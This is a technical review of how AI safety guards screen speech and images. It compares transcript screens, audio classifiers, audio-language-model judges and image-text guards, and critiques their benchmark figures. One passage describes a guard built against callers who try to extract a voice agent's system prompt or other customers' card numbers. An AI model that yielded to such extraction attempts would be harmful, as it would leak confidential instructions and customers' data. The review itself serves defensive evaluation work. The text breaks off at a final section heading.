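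Similar evidence exists for the detection of toxic speech, meaning speech that people typically consider offensive, threatening or harmful. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) checked the automatic transcripts of 1,954 English and Spanish recordings by hand, corrected the 21% that contained mistakes and ran the text classifiers again. F1 improved only marginally, and the rate of false alarms on recordings that mention groups, such as women or Muslims, hardly changed. Since the corrected transcripts are what a nearly perfect recogniser would produce, better speech recognition could have achieved little more on these recordings.

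The result may not hold for every kind of harm. Insults often use words that are common in a speech recogniser's training data, but a dangerous request may depend on the name of a drug or chemical, which the recogniser is more likely to get wrong. Tests of transcript screening should include many of these names.

A made-up example shows how the errors add up. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful requests with clean transcripts but only 50% of those with garbled ones. If g is the share of harmful requests that come out garbled, recall is:

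$$\text{recall} = 0.90 \times (1 - g) + 0.50 \times g$$

Recall is 88% when 5% of transcripts are garbled and 78% when 30% are. But if the classifier could catch 85% of the garbled requests, recall would be 88.5% even with 30% garbled. An operator therefore needs to measure both how often transcripts are garbled and how well the classifier works on garbled ones.

By the same calculation, if the recogniser garbles 5% of harmful requests in one accent and 30% in another, the screen misses 12% of harmful requests in the first accent and 22% in the second. An average over all users would not show this difference.

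Bell and colleagues cite earlier research showing that recognisers produce worse transcripts for some accents, but there is little evidence on how this affects screening. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, reports in its 2023 service card for Transcribe Toxicity Detection that the system correctly labelled at least 94% of natural, harmless speech examples in each of 65 demographic groups. That is reassuring about false alarms, but harmless recordings can't show whether the system misses more harmful speech in some accents than in others.

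There is even less evidence on noise. When Kang and colleagues mixed background noise into their speech recordings, AudioGuard's combined accuracy fell from 83.2% to 79.3%. That score also includes recognising the speaker, so transcript screening may account for only part of the drop.

### What no transcript holds

Even a perfect transcript contains only the words. A friend might say "I know where you live" with a laugh when offering to return a forgotten coat, while a stranger might say it slowly as a threat. A text guard receives the same five words in both cases, so it has to give them the same label unless the rest of the conversation distinguishes them.

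The transcript also leaves out who is speaking and any sounds other than speech, so screening the transcript alone can't enforce rules about children's voices, impersonation or screams.

AWS tried to recover some of this with a toxicity detector that scores a recording using both its transcript and its acoustic features. It was built for recorded US English speech, such as voice chat from online games, where players may trade friendly insults in a tone that makes them harmless.

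Adding sound to a transcript screen doesn't automatically improve it. Bell and colleagues compared two versions of a classifier trained on both speech and text. One received the recording and the transcript, and the other received only the transcript. The version with the recording raised fewer false alarms when speakers mentioned a group, but it had the lowest overall F1 of the four systems in the study. On ambiguous recordings, it did no better than Detoxify, an ordinary text classifier, as neither raised any false alarms.

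Tone and speaker matter less when a spoken request could have been typed. Screening the transcript therefore covers much of the policy for an assistant that mainly answers questions. It works less well for a companion app that has to stop sexual conversations with children.

### Why most tests flatter the transcript route

Most tests of speech screening use written examples that researchers have converted to speech. The harm is therefore in the words, and a transcript can preserve all of it. Computer-generated voices also tend to speak clearly, in complete sentences and without anyone talking over them, which makes transcription easier.

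Synthetic speech lets researchers reuse labeled text benchmarks and produce the same sentence in many voices. AWS adds that it spares people from having to read highly offensive statements aloud. At a threshold of 0.6, AWS's detector caught at least 61% of synthetic toxic statements for every identity group mentioned. The 94% result for harmless speech came from natural recordings, so the two figures shouldn't be combined into one estimate of performance.

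In 2024, OpenAI warned that its synthetic tests of GPT-4o might not capture intonation, background noise or cross-talk (people speaking over each other), and that the model could behave differently in real use.

Two studies seem to suggest that synthetic speech is about as hard to screen as human speech. An and colleagues recorded ten people reading 300 of their test sentences and generated synthetic versions of the same sentences. Their best transcript screen was 77.0% accurate on the human voices and 75.0% on the synthetic ones. But the volunteers read prepared sentences in silent rooms, and the researchers had removed sentences that didn't suit speech, so the test leaves out the noise and hesitation of ordinary conversation.

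The sentences came from a written hate-speech dataset, which also helps explain why the transcript screen beat a classifier that worked directly on the sound (77.0% to 71.4% on the human recordings). A test whose labels depend on tone might favour the sound-based classifier.

In the second study, *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) generated new speech for individual turns in 100 harmless dialogues, keeping the words the same. Several models then scored each dialogue for safety from 0 to 1. The new speech raised the scores by only 0.014 to 0.031, and Whisper's word error rate barely changed. However, the original speech was also synthetic, so the experiment shows that replacing one synthetic recording with another has little effect, but doesn't measure the difference between synthetic and natural speech.

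OpenAI tested GPT-Live on audio from real conversations that users had agreed to share, and on prompts that it wrote to match its safety policies and converted to speech. The real conversations had longer histories, more ambiguous requests and users who kept trying to steer the model towards unsafe replies. OpenAI cautions that strong results on the synthetic prompts may not carry over to real use. These tests assess the model's replies, but the warning applies equally to a transcript screen.

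An operator can check its own screen by adapting the method of Bell and colleagues. It would need a few hundred real recordings from users who have agreed to share them, each with an accurate human transcript and a label of harmful or harmless. The operator would then run the classifier on both the human and the automatic transcripts. A better speech recogniser could recover the harmful requests that the classifier catches only in the human transcripts. Catching the requests it misses in both would require a better text classifier or a screen that uses the sound.

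## Screening the sound itself

Audio-native screening classifies the recording directly, so it can use the tone, voices and background sounds that a transcript leaves out. Developers can train a small classifier on top of an existing speech encoder, prompt an audio-language model to act as a judge, or combine specialised detectors with written rules. Published results range from 99% accuracy on studio recordings to an F1 of 43.7 on natural speech, and much of that difference comes from how the systems were tested.

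### A small classifier on a speech encoder

A speech recogniser such as Whisper has an audio encoder and a decoder that writes the transcript one token at a time, which is slow. A classifier that works on the encoder's vectors can classify the audio before the transcript is finished.

Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, describe a guard of this kind from the company Emvo. It looks for attacks on voice agents, such as a caller asking for the system prompt or another customer's card number. It works in four steps:

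1. The software pads or cuts the recording to 30 seconds and converts it to a spectrogram.
2. The encoder of Whisper-small turns the spectrogram into 1,500 vectors, one for every fiftieth of a second.
3. The classifier averages the vectors $e_t$ over all $T$ time steps:

$$h = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t$$

4. Two small network layers turn the average into a probability that the recording is malicious. The default threshold is 0.2.

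Emvo left Whisper unchanged and trained only the last step, which has about 130,000 parameters. On a fast graphics card, the system returns a verdict in 45 to 60 milliseconds, or both a verdict and a transcript in 180 to 220.

Averaging takes little compute, but it can dilute a short command. In a 30-second message, a two-second command supplies only 100 of the 1,500 vectors. Padding could dilute a very short recording in the same way. Two of the guard's seven misses in testing were phrases shorter than two seconds, though Ranjan and colleagues attribute these misses to ambiguous wording.

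Voice actors recorded 6,310 English clips in studios. The clips averaged eight seconds and totaled about 14 hours. On the 947 clips kept for testing, VoiceSHIELD-Small flagged 293 of 300 malicious clips and one of 647 safe ones, for 97.7% recall, 99.7% precision and 99.2% accuracy.

These figures are weak evidence of how the guard would perform in a real product. The safe clips are requests such as "Set a timer for 10 minutes", while the malicious ones mention system prompts, passwords and API keys, so a keyword filter on the transcript might separate them nearly as well. Ranjan and colleagues don't compare their guard's accuracy with a transcript screen's, and they describe no harmless requests that resemble malicious ones, such as one from a customer who has forgotten their password. The test therefore can't show whether the guard uses anything in the sound beyond the words.

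The errors also suggest that the guard would be less reliable on audio recorded outside a studio. Four of the seven missed clips had heavy background noise, and the one false alarm was a clip with overlapping speech and a speaker with a non-native accent. Ranjan and colleagues have not measured how telephone compression or poor microphones affect the guard, and they recommend using it only alongside other defences.

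A smaller problem is that their threshold table gives 98.0% recall at the default threshold, while the main results give 97.7%, a difference of one clip. The table also gives 98.45% at a threshold of 0.1, which would mean missing 4.65 of the 300 malicious clips. An operator shouldn't choose a threshold based on differences this small.

### Classifiers for live voice chat

Online games have screened speech between players for several years, and the volume makes transcription expensive. *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment* (2024) explains that a compact audio classifier scales better because it skips a speech recogniser's slow, word-by-word decoding. Its method uses a text encoder to help train the speech encoder, so the classifier learns from written language but needs only audio when it runs.

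Another reason to classify the sound is that voice classification depends on volume and tone as well as words, according to *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024), by the gaming platform Roblox.

Roblox has released three versions of its classifier for anyone to use. *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025) reports that recall on English voice chat, at a false positive rate of 1%, rose from 30.9% in the first version to 59.1% in the second. Roblox trained the third version, described in *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026), on 250,000 hours of speech labelled by software and 29,000 hours labelled by people. That version covers 30 languages and scores eight kinds of violation, including harassment, sexual content and requests for personal information.

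Across those languages, weighted by how much players use each one, recall is 61% at a 1% false positive rate. Roblox also publishes the results for each language, of which these are five:

| Language | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | 75.2% | 94.9% |
| English | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| Spanish | 59.7% | 68.7% |
| Arabic | 30.2% | 79.5% |
| Czech | 29.5% | 67.1% |

Based on its recall, the classifier misses about a third of violations in English and more than two thirds in Czech. Precision is not comparable between languages because the tests contain different proportions of abuse. At a false positive rate of 1%, the English precision of 68.5% implies that about 3% of the English test clips contain abuse, while the Polish figures imply about 20%. This difference is largely why flags are more often correct in Polish.

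VoiceSHIELD-Small misses far less after training on a tiny fraction of the data, but its task is different and its actors read prepared lines. Roblox's figures are probably a better guide to ordinary conversation, although outsiders can't check them because the test recordings are internal. Roblox also excluded disruptive audio, the category that depends most on sound, from the evaluation, so the published recall could come mainly from recognising words.

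### Asking an audio-language model to judge

An audio-language model can screen recordings without special training. The operator sends it a recording and a written policy, asks whether the recording violates the policy, and can change the policy by editing the prompt. But one network processes the words and the sound together, and the answer alone doesn't show whether it was based on the words or the sound.

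There is good reason to suspect that audio models usually rely on a speaker's words more than the tone. *ParaS2S* (2025), which needed an automatic judge of spoken replies, found in preliminary experiments that models such as ChatGPT and Gemini tend to infer vocal qualities from the words. Such a model might describe "I'm so happy for you" as cheerful even if the speaker sounds bitter. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) cites a study in which audio-language models scored close to chance when tone was the only clue, often answering "neutral". It also cites an analysis of the models' networks, which found that the early layers encode tone but the middle layers gradually suppress it in favour of content.

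A test for this problem keeps the words and changes only the delivery. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) applies it to models that judge which of two replies better suits a speaker, and the same method would work for safety. A tester could record "I know where you live" once with a laugh and once as a slow threat, then ask the model three things:

- What is the speaker's tone?
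- If a written note gives the tone, is the message a threat?
- Is the recording a threat?

A judge may answer the first two correctly but fail the third, which means it can identify the tone and what it implies but doesn't use this when judging the recording. The paper tests Gemini, GPT and open models, and finds that overall accuracy isn't enough to show that a judge is reliable. If most test cases can be judged from the words alone, a judge that ignores tone can still score well.

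*ParaS2S* also describes a remedy. Its developers trained their tone analysers on sets of recordings of the same words spoken in different styles, so the analysers could not infer the style from the words.

Ivry and Watanabe tested judges on whole conversations. They had GPT-4o rewrite 100 harmless dialogues, one turn at a time, across eight categories of harm and five levels of severity. A speech generator then voiced each new turn, using the original speaker's voice as a reference. This produced 24,000 unsafe dialogues, each with one turn changed from a safe original. The judges scored them for safety from 0 to 1, using the audio, the transcript or both.

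To measure sensitivity, Ivry and Watanabe take a judge's average score $s_0$ on the safe dialogues, subtract its average $s_i$ at each severity level $i$, and keep the smallest difference:

$$\text{Sensitivity} = \min_{i \in \{1,\dots,5\}} (s_0 - s_i)$$

Suppose a judge's scores average 0.80 on safe dialogues, 0.74 on very mild harm and 0.30 on severe harm, with the other levels in between. Its sensitivity is 0.06 because its average score drops only that much from safe dialogues to very mild harm. Sensitivity is useful for comparing judges, but an operator can't use it to work out how many harmful dialogues a judge would flag, because it is based on averages.

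The audio carried evidence that the transcript lacked, but giving a judge both didn't always help, and with some models the two interfered with each other. A judge's strengths also depended on the wording of the prompt. The prompts that detected mild harm best made it harder to tell mild from severe, while those that ranked severity best hardly lowered the score for mild harm. An operator that wants to block severe requests and send mild ones to a reviewer may need to test a separate prompt for each job.

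Human raters listened to 160 of the dialogues with the transcript in front of them. On average, they recognised 97% of the unsafe ones but marked 15% of the safe ones as unsafe. People looking for harm may find it in innocent speech, and a judge prompted to look for harm could plausibly do the same.

### Separate detectors joined by rules

Kang and colleagues argue against using one audio model for everything. Training it would require many recordings labelled for both sound and content, which are expensive to collect. Each product also needs different checks. A voice-cloning service mainly has to recognise protected voices, while a chat service mainly has to screen what people say.

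Their AudioGuard therefore splits the work between TextGuard, which scores the transcript, and SoundGuard, which scores voices and other sounds. SoundGuard is built on ECAPA-TDNN, an encoder designed to tell speakers apart. Kang and colleagues generally kept the encoder fixed and trained a small network on top of it. SoundGuard scores each label separately, so one recording can score high for both a child's voice and gunfire.

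An operator's rule $r$ names a set of sound labels $S_r$ and a set of content labels $C_r$, and it fires only if every named label reaches its threshold $\tau$:

$$\phi_r(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{c}) = \left( \bigwedge_{k \in S_r} s_k \ge \tau_k \right) \wedge \left( \bigwedge_{\ell \in C_r} c_\ell \ge \tau_\ell \right)$$

Here $s_k$ is SoundGuard's score for sound label $k$, $c_\ell$ is TextGuard's score for content label $\ell$, and $\wedge$ means "and".

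Take a companion app that blocks sexual conversations with children. For one message, SoundGuard gives "child's voice" a score of 0.8 and TextGuard gives "sexual content" 0.7. Both thresholds are 0.5:

$$(0.8 \ge 0.5) \wedge (0.7 \ge 0.5) = \text{true}$$

The rule fires and the app blocks the message. If the scores were 0.4 and 0.99, the rule would not fire, even though their average is well above 0.5. Requiring both scores to be high enough stops the app from blocking adults for sexual content alone, but it also means the app misses a child whenever either detector scores too low. When several rules fire, a priority list determines whether the app allows the message, blocks it or sends it for review.

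One weakness of the rule is that each score applies to the whole recording. If an adult asks a question about sex while a child talks in the background, both scores may pass their thresholds even though the child said nothing sexual. An app used in family homes would need to separate the speakers before scoring the recording.

Kang and colleagues compared AudioGuard with general-purpose models prompted as judges, using their combined score, which requires both the sound label and the content label to be right. For recordings without speech, only the sound label counts.

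| Test set | AudioGuard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 83.2% | 35.7% | 28.9% |
| Speech with added noise | 79.3% | 35.5% | 27.4% |
| Harmful sounds without speech | 87.6% | 74.9% | 72.0% |
| ElevenLabs set | 89.0% | 73.2% | 40.0% |

Added noise cost AudioGuard more points than either judge, but it had much more to lose.

A larger encoder didn't clearly improve the system. Replacing ECAPA-TDNN with WavLM-Large raised accuracy on the speech set from 83.2% to 85.3%, but lowered it on the ElevenLabs set from 89.0% to 84.5%.

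### How much of AudioGuard's lead is real

Nearly all of AudioGuard's lead of more than 47 points on the speech set comes from recognising speakers. Gemini 3 classified the content of those recordings about as well as TextGuard did, but its combined score is low because it rarely gave the right speaker label.

The prompt asked each judge to answer with a celebrity's name, "Child" or "Unknown Speaker", and the scoring software accepted only exact matches. SoundGuard had learned a fixed list of names, but the judges received no list. A judge may also have declined to name a real person from their voice, perhaps for privacy reasons, and the software would have counted that as an error. Kang and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so it's unclear how much of the gap refusals explain.

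Results on four benchmarks from other researchers also support this. In those benchmarks, an unspecified speaker counts as "Unknown Speaker", so the judges seldom need to recognise anyone, and AudioGuard leads Gemini 3 by only one to six points.

AudioSafetyBench also leaves out the harmful speech that an ordinary moderation tool catches from the transcript. Everyday traffic probably contains more of that speech and fewer cloned voices of politicians, so an operator who added SoundGuard to a transcript screen should expect a smaller gain than on the benchmark.

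Some of the published numbers also conflict with the scoring rule:

- **Speech.** For all six systems in the comparison, the combined score equals the score for the sound label alone, to three decimal places. This would require every system to have judged the content correctly each time it got the speaker right, including Audio Flamingo 3, which judged only 52.3% of the content correctly. It seems more likely that the table repeats the speaker scores. In that case, AudioGuard's true combined accuracy lies between 76.8% and 83.2%.
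- **ElevenLabs set.** AudioGuard's combined score is 89.0%, which is impossible if SoundGuard alone scores only 79.0%. Both figures recur elsewhere in the paper, so it is hard to tell which is wrong. If SoundGuard's figure is right, AudioGuard leads Gemini 3 by at most six points on this set, not sixteen.
- **Sounds without speech.** Only the sound label counts here, so the combined and sound-only scores should match. Gemini 3 has 74.9% in one table and 57.3% in the other, and GPT-Audio has 72.0% and 45.2%. The judges' prompt also had no line for reporting a sound. A judge that recognised a gunshot could at best answer "unsafe - Weapons", and Kang and colleagues don't explain how they scored such answers.

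Separate detectors are still a reasonable idea. Even on the least favourable reading of the speech result, AudioGuard is far better at recognising particular voices, which a transcript screen cannot do at all. But the comparison mostly shows that a trained detector beats a judge that wasn't prepared for the task. A fairer test would ask the judges "Is this speaker a child or an adult?" and report the answers separately from the celebrity names. A child-safety rule depends on telling children from adults, and the published accuracy does not show how often SoundGuard mistakes a high-voiced adult for a child.

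### Toxic speech in natural recordings

Most of these tests use synthetic voices or actors. *MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) uses natural speech in 30 languages, including 20,000 English clips of two to eight seconds. Annotators marked 16% of the English clips as toxic. They also recorded whether the harm lay in particular words or in the effect on the listener, for example through a raised voice, an aggressive tone or a veiled threat.

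The same researchers at Meta built a classifier that accepts either speech or its transcript. An encoder turns the input into a fixed-size vector, and a small network labels that vector. The researchers report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen toxic clip gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, which would be 0.5 for a classifier that guessed.

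On English clips, the classifier's AUC is 0.63 from the sound and 0.75 from the transcript. At 40% precision, it catches 23% of toxic clips from the sound and 67% from the transcript. Averaged over all 30 languages, the AUCs are almost equal, at 0.79 from the sound and 0.80 from the transcript, so the English gap doesn't show that sound is always the worse choice.

The choice of clips also favours transcripts. Costa-jussà and colleagues found likely toxic clips by running a text classifier over transcripts, and they acknowledge that this may bias the dataset towards harm in the words. The classifier would seldom have flagged a polite sentence spoken in a menacing voice.

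OmniGuard-7B, which Zhu and colleagues trained on audio as well as text and pictures, has an F1 of 87.8 on a synthetic speech benchmark but only 43.7 on English MuTox clips. That was still the best MuTox result in their comparison, ahead of GPT-4o at 38.7 and Qwen2-Audio at 26.9. Flagging every clip would score 28.6, higher than Qwen2-Audio. OmniGuard-7B's training data included 13,617 MuTox clips, so unfamiliar material can't explain its low score.

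The guard's accuracy on the test was 75.4%. Together with the F1 score and the number of toxic clips, this implies that it caught about 57% of the toxic clips and flagged about 21% of the harmless ones. Only about 35% of its flags were correct.

Part of the low score comes from the small share of toxic clips. If half the clips were toxic and the error rates stayed the same, F1 would be about 64, which would close nearly half of the gap with synthetic speech.

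Unclear labels probably account for much of the rest. The guidelines count profanity as toxic but exclude "school sucks!" because the remark isn't aimed at a person. Costa-jussà and colleagues acknowledge that people differ widely in what they find toxic, and annotators had only a few seconds of speech to judge. Even the transcript classifier reaches an AUC of just 0.75 in English, which suggests that the labels are hard to predict from the words.

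Noisy recordings and unclear pronunciation may also contribute, though probably less. Bell and colleagues found that correcting transcripts of natural speech by hand barely improved toxicity detection, so transcription errors were not the main difficulty there.

To separate these causes, researchers could set aside the MuTox clips whose harm lies in the delivery, generate clear synthetic speech from the transcripts of the rest, and run OmniGuard-7B on both versions. If it scored about the same on each, the difficulty would lie in the words and their labels. If it scored much higher on the synthetic version, a guard that performs well on generated speech would need more training on natural recordings before being used with real callers.

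## Screening images, alone and together with text

A developer can screen an image by converting it to text and passing that text to the product's existing text guard, much as a transcript screen does with speech. The developer can instead install a guard that takes the image alone, or one that takes the image and the user's text together. Only a guard that takes both can reliably catch a joint risk. Such guards are hard to evaluate because many test sets contain no harmless image-text pairs.

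### Turning the picture into words

OCR extracts the text in an image, and a captioning model describes the rest. The text guard then receives the user's message, the extracted text and the caption as one prompt, which a human reviewer can also read.

For a photographed note or a screenshot of a request, OCR alone should be enough. It may also be enough for much of MM-SafetyBench, a widely used set of 5,040 harmful image-text pairs. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical prompt from the set, in which the name of an activity is printed at the bottom of the picture and the text asks for the steps to carry it out. A text guard with OCR could flag that request without analyzing the rest of the picture.

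Captions lose details that can matter for safety. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a photograph of a damaged lifting sling, a strap for hoisting heavy loads. "A yellow strap on a workshop floor" might be an accurate caption, but it omits the damage, so a text guard that received it would have no basis for flagging a question about how to lift a load with the sling. The captioning model had only the image, without the question that made the damage relevant. A developer can give it the question as well, but then it has to determine what bears on safety, which is most of the guard's job.

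Hateful memes are hard to screen because the insult may depend on how the text and photograph fit together and on which group of people they refer to. Extracting the text with OCR and describing the photograph with a captioning model can therefore miss it. Memes were generally the hardest of the six image tests in *SingGuard*, by Bai and colleagues, and no model's F1 on them was above about 87. The paper says memes were the hardest test for every model, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 87 on memes and clearly lower on three of the other five tests.

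No published experiment seems to have tested the same guard separately on a set of pictures and on their captions, so nobody can say how much less accurate a guard is when it screens captions instead of pictures. Results on existing benchmarks could easily mislead. He and colleagues cite VLSBench, a test set whose makers found that the text in many image benchmarks reveals what the picture shows. If a photograph of a weapon comes with the question "How do I build the weapon in this picture?", a text guard can flag the request without a caption. An operator comparing captions with direct image screening should use only image-text pairs whose text is harmless by itself.

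### Guards that take only the image

An image-only guard suits profile pictures and other uploads that arrive without a request. It can also start screening before the user has typed anything.

LlavaGuard is the best-documented image guard. Its dataset has 4,940 images, nine harm categories and four safety levels, according to *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Google's ShieldGemma 2 also screens images. *SafeAtlas-VL* draws on the visual risks covered by both guards for its own list of 15 categories and 55 subcategories.

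Zhu, Wen and colleagues ran LlavaGuard and several general-purpose models on image-only benchmarks. They published F1 and accuracy but no false positive rates, so the figures below are calculated from those scores and the share of harmless images in each benchmark. Llama Guard 3 Vision, one of the guards tested, labelled every image safe, so its accuracy equals that share, which is 55.8% on VLGuard and 61.9% on UnsafeBench.

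| Model | VLGuard: recall | VLGuard: false positive rate | UnsafeBench: recall | UnsafeBench: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard 7B | 68% | 21% | 52% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 13% | 41% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 91% | 35% | 73% | 14% |

LlavaGuard misses nearly half of the harmful images in UnsafeBench and flags a fifth of the harmless ones in VLGuard. The much larger Qwen3-VL catches more harmful images in both sets but also flags more harmless ones, so its F1 score is higher partly because its threshold is stricter.

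The same calculation gives inconsistent results on the third benchmark, LlavaGuard's own. Llama Guard 3 Vision's accuracy of 75.0% would mean that 25% of the images are harmful, but LlavaGuard's F1 of 79.6 and accuracy of 82.0% are possible together only if at least 35% are harmful. Either at least one of these numbers is wrong, or the team computed them on different images.

Performance also varies by the type of harm. In Bai and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 of 89.5 on violence but 73.6 on crime scenes and 49.6 on UnsafeBench. The best version of their guard averaged 91.4 across the six tests, compared with 85.7 for GuardReasoner-VL (described later in this section).

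An image-only guard has no access to the user's request, however accurate it is. A photograph of a medicine cabinet looks the same whether the user wants to check expiry dates or find out which bottles make a fatal dose.

### Why Llama Guard 3 Vision labelled every image safe

Meta released Llama Guard 3 Vision, an 11-billion-parameter guard model, to screen conversations that include images. When Zhu, Wen and colleagues tested it on their three image-only benchmarks, it flagged no images and so had an F1 of 0 on each. They attribute this to its purpose, since it was trained to assess conversations about images, not images alone.

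The explanation is plausible, because a guard trained to decide whether a user's request breaks a rule may not flag a violent photograph that comes without a request. Bai and colleagues found similar results in their own image-only tests, where the model's F1 was 0.25 on weapons and 18.75 on violence.

But the missing text can't be the whole explanation, because the guard is also weak on images that come with a request. In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured an F1 of 41.9 for it on BeaverTails-V, a set of image-text requests. All the requests in that dataset are harmful, so precision is 100%, and an F1 of 41.9 means the guard caught only about 27% of them.

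Users often send a picture with no text, or with a message as short as "?". An operator using a guard made for conversations should test that case separately and check recall as well as accuracy, because Llama Guard 3 Vision had an accuracy of 56 to 75% even though it flagged nothing.

### Guards for text, images and pairs

Llama Guard 4 combines Meta's earlier text and vision guards in one 12-billion-parameter model, which Meta cut down from Llama 4 Scout. GuardReasoner-VL comes in 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Its training began with 123,000 examples containing 631,000 reasoning steps, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to improve its accuracy and control the length of its reasoning.

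In the tests by Zhu, Liu and colleagues that gave Llama Guard 4 its average F1 of 38.8 on prompts with images, GuardReasoner-VL 7B averaged 76.1. Three quarters of those prompts pair an image with text. Splitting the averages, with each benchmark weighted by its size as in the original, gives a clearer picture:

| Guard | Image alone | Image with text | All prompts with images |
|---|---|---|---|
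| Llama Guard 4 | 22.2 | 44.2 | 38.8 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 75.6 | 76.3 | 76.1 |

Llama Guard 4 does about half as well on images alone as on images with text, so it seems to have inherited some of its predecessor's weakness. GuardReasoner-VL, whose training data included images without text, scores almost the same on both.

Yu and colleagues argue that earlier guards did poorly on images because their training data was mostly text. For ProGuard, they assembled 87,024 examples in nearly equal parts: 29,070 texts, 27,954 images and 30,000 pairs. They also balanced safe and unsafe examples. On BeaverTails-V, ProGuard 7B has an F1 of 88.4, compared with 80.5 for GuardReasoner-VL and 44.5 for Llama Guard 4. The requests are all harmful, so these scores correspond to recall of about 79%, 67% and 29%, and they don't measure false alarms.

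On LlavaGuard's image set, ProGuard scores 74.3 and GuardReasoner-VL 70.4. Llama Guard 4 scores 55.0, which is hard to reconcile with the 3.9 that Zhu, Liu and colleagues measured for it on a set of the same name. The two teams may have used different formulas. Yu and colleagues also report an F1 of 91.6 for Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, while Zhu, Liu and colleagues report 48.7. A gap like that would arise if Yu and colleagues averaged the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts, weighted by the number of prompts of each kind.

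Under that formula, a guard that passes every image scores about 55 if a little over two thirds of the images are harmless, so Llama Guard 4 may have missed nearly all the harmful images in both tests. This is a guess, because the formula would also give Llama Guard 3 Vision about 55 for passing everything, but Yu and colleagues report 0.

### Why two separate screens can't catch a joint risk

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkingGuard*, call joint risks "multimodal implicit risks". Suppose an operator screens the text with one guard and the picture with another, and blocks the message if either guard flags it. To catch "I want to fly" sent with a photograph of a person on a rooftop, the text guard would have to flag that sentence wherever it appears, or the image guard would have to flag every such photograph, and either would block harmless messages.

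Adding the two guards' scores seems to offer a way out, since a slightly worrying sentence and a slightly worrying picture could then cross the threshold together. This works for one pair but fails as soon as there are two. Take a second joint risk, a photograph of a bottle of bleach with the question "What can I mix this with?" Let a be the image guard's score, b the text guard's score and τ the threshold. If the system catches both risky pairs, then:

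$$a(\text{rooftop}) + b(\text{fly}) \ge \tau \quad \text{and} \quad a(\text{bleach}) + b(\text{mix}) \ge \tau$$

Adding the two inequalities and regrouping the terms gives:

$$[a(\text{rooftop}) + b(\text{mix})] + [a(\text{bleach}) + b(\text{fly})] \ge 2\tau$$

At least one of the swapped pairs must therefore reach the threshold too. The operator then blocks either a rooftop photograph with a question about mixing or a photograph of a bleach bottle with a remark about flying, although neither makes much sense as a threat. Better guards for each input would not help, because the problem is scoring the two inputs separately.

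A guard that processes both inputs in one network doesn't have this limit, but it still has to learn the combinations. He and colleagues cite results from the VLSU test set in which models had difficulty judging the image and text together even when they could classify each separately.

*Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) proposes a detector called FlowGuard that compares what a model predicts from the text alone, from the image alone and from both. It relies on the assumption that the three predictions are compatible in ordinary use and that an attack makes the combined one diverge. This approach could flag harmless questions. A model can predict little from "What is this?" without the picture, so a large change when the picture is added may only mean that the user asked about the image.

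### Where the training pairs come from

A guard can learn to detect joint risk only from image-text pairs whose label depends on both the image and the text. Such pairs are scarce, and the usual ways of making them have weaknesses.

Yu and colleagues took their harmful pairs from BeaverTails-V. That dataset has no harmless requests, so they added harmless pairs from a large collection of ordinary images and text for training vision models. This balances the numbers, but a guard could learn to tell the two datasets apart by their style. A fairer harmless example would share its photograph or question with a harmful one.

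Wang, Zhu and colleagues built their dataset, SafeAtlas-VL, on a much larger scale. They started with more than 200 million photographs, plus synthetic images, and used an image-matching model to find pictures that resembled over 8,480 written descriptions of risky subjects and scenes. Other models wrote four requests for each selected image and four replies to each request. The final dataset has 1.5 million examples, including 528,916 image-request pairs.

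Three existing guards then labelled the pairs. Qwen3Guard has three possible labels, and GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 have two each, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible combinations. The researchers grouped these into five levels, with pairs on which all three guards agree at the safe or unsafe end and disputed pairs in between. Unlike a majority vote, this scale records disagreement between the guards, so it suits an operator who wants to send uncertain cases to a reviewer.

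It is a poor way to label joint risk, though. Qwen3Guard can't process the image, and Llama Guard 4 misses most harmful pairs in the tests above. If a risky combination gets past all three guards, the dataset records it as clearly safe, and a new guard trained on the data learns the same mistake. Human reviewers judged the labels correct for 94.3% of the 4,500 examples they checked, but joint risks may be too rare in that sample to affect the figure.

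The guards trained on this data nevertheless do well on image-text requests. He et al. tested SafeAtlas-8B on SPA-VL. It scored an F1 of 81.1, close to GuardReasoner-VL 7B at 83.5 and far above Llama Guard 4 at 59.6. SPA-VL's requests are harmful by construction, so these scores again measure recall.

*Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), which concerns services that generate video with sound, adds three explicit rules to training. When harmless inputs combine into something harmful, the model must give the combination a higher risk score than each input. If one input is harmful, harmless material around it should not lower the score much. If the inputs and their combination are all safe, the model should not raise the score without reason. The last rule is meant to prevent false alarms on harmless pairs, and developers of chat guards could adopt it.

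He and colleagues built their examples in groups of four, crossing two images with two requests. One group uses two close-ups of the lifting sling, with these labels:

| | "Lift a load with it" | "Use it in a lesson, with no load" |
|---|---|---|
| Close-up of the damaged part | Joint risk; warn | No joint risk; allow |
| Close-up of another part | No joint risk; warn the user to check the whole sling | No joint risk; allow |

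A guard that treats every damaged sling as dangerous mislabels the lesson, and one that reacts to the word "lift" mislabels the second photograph. A guard has to use both the image and the text to label all four correctly. The training data has just 288 such groups and the test set 123, but people checked every label. Two annotators agreed on the right action for only 85.5% of all requests and replies in the larger dataset.

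### Warning the user instead of blocking

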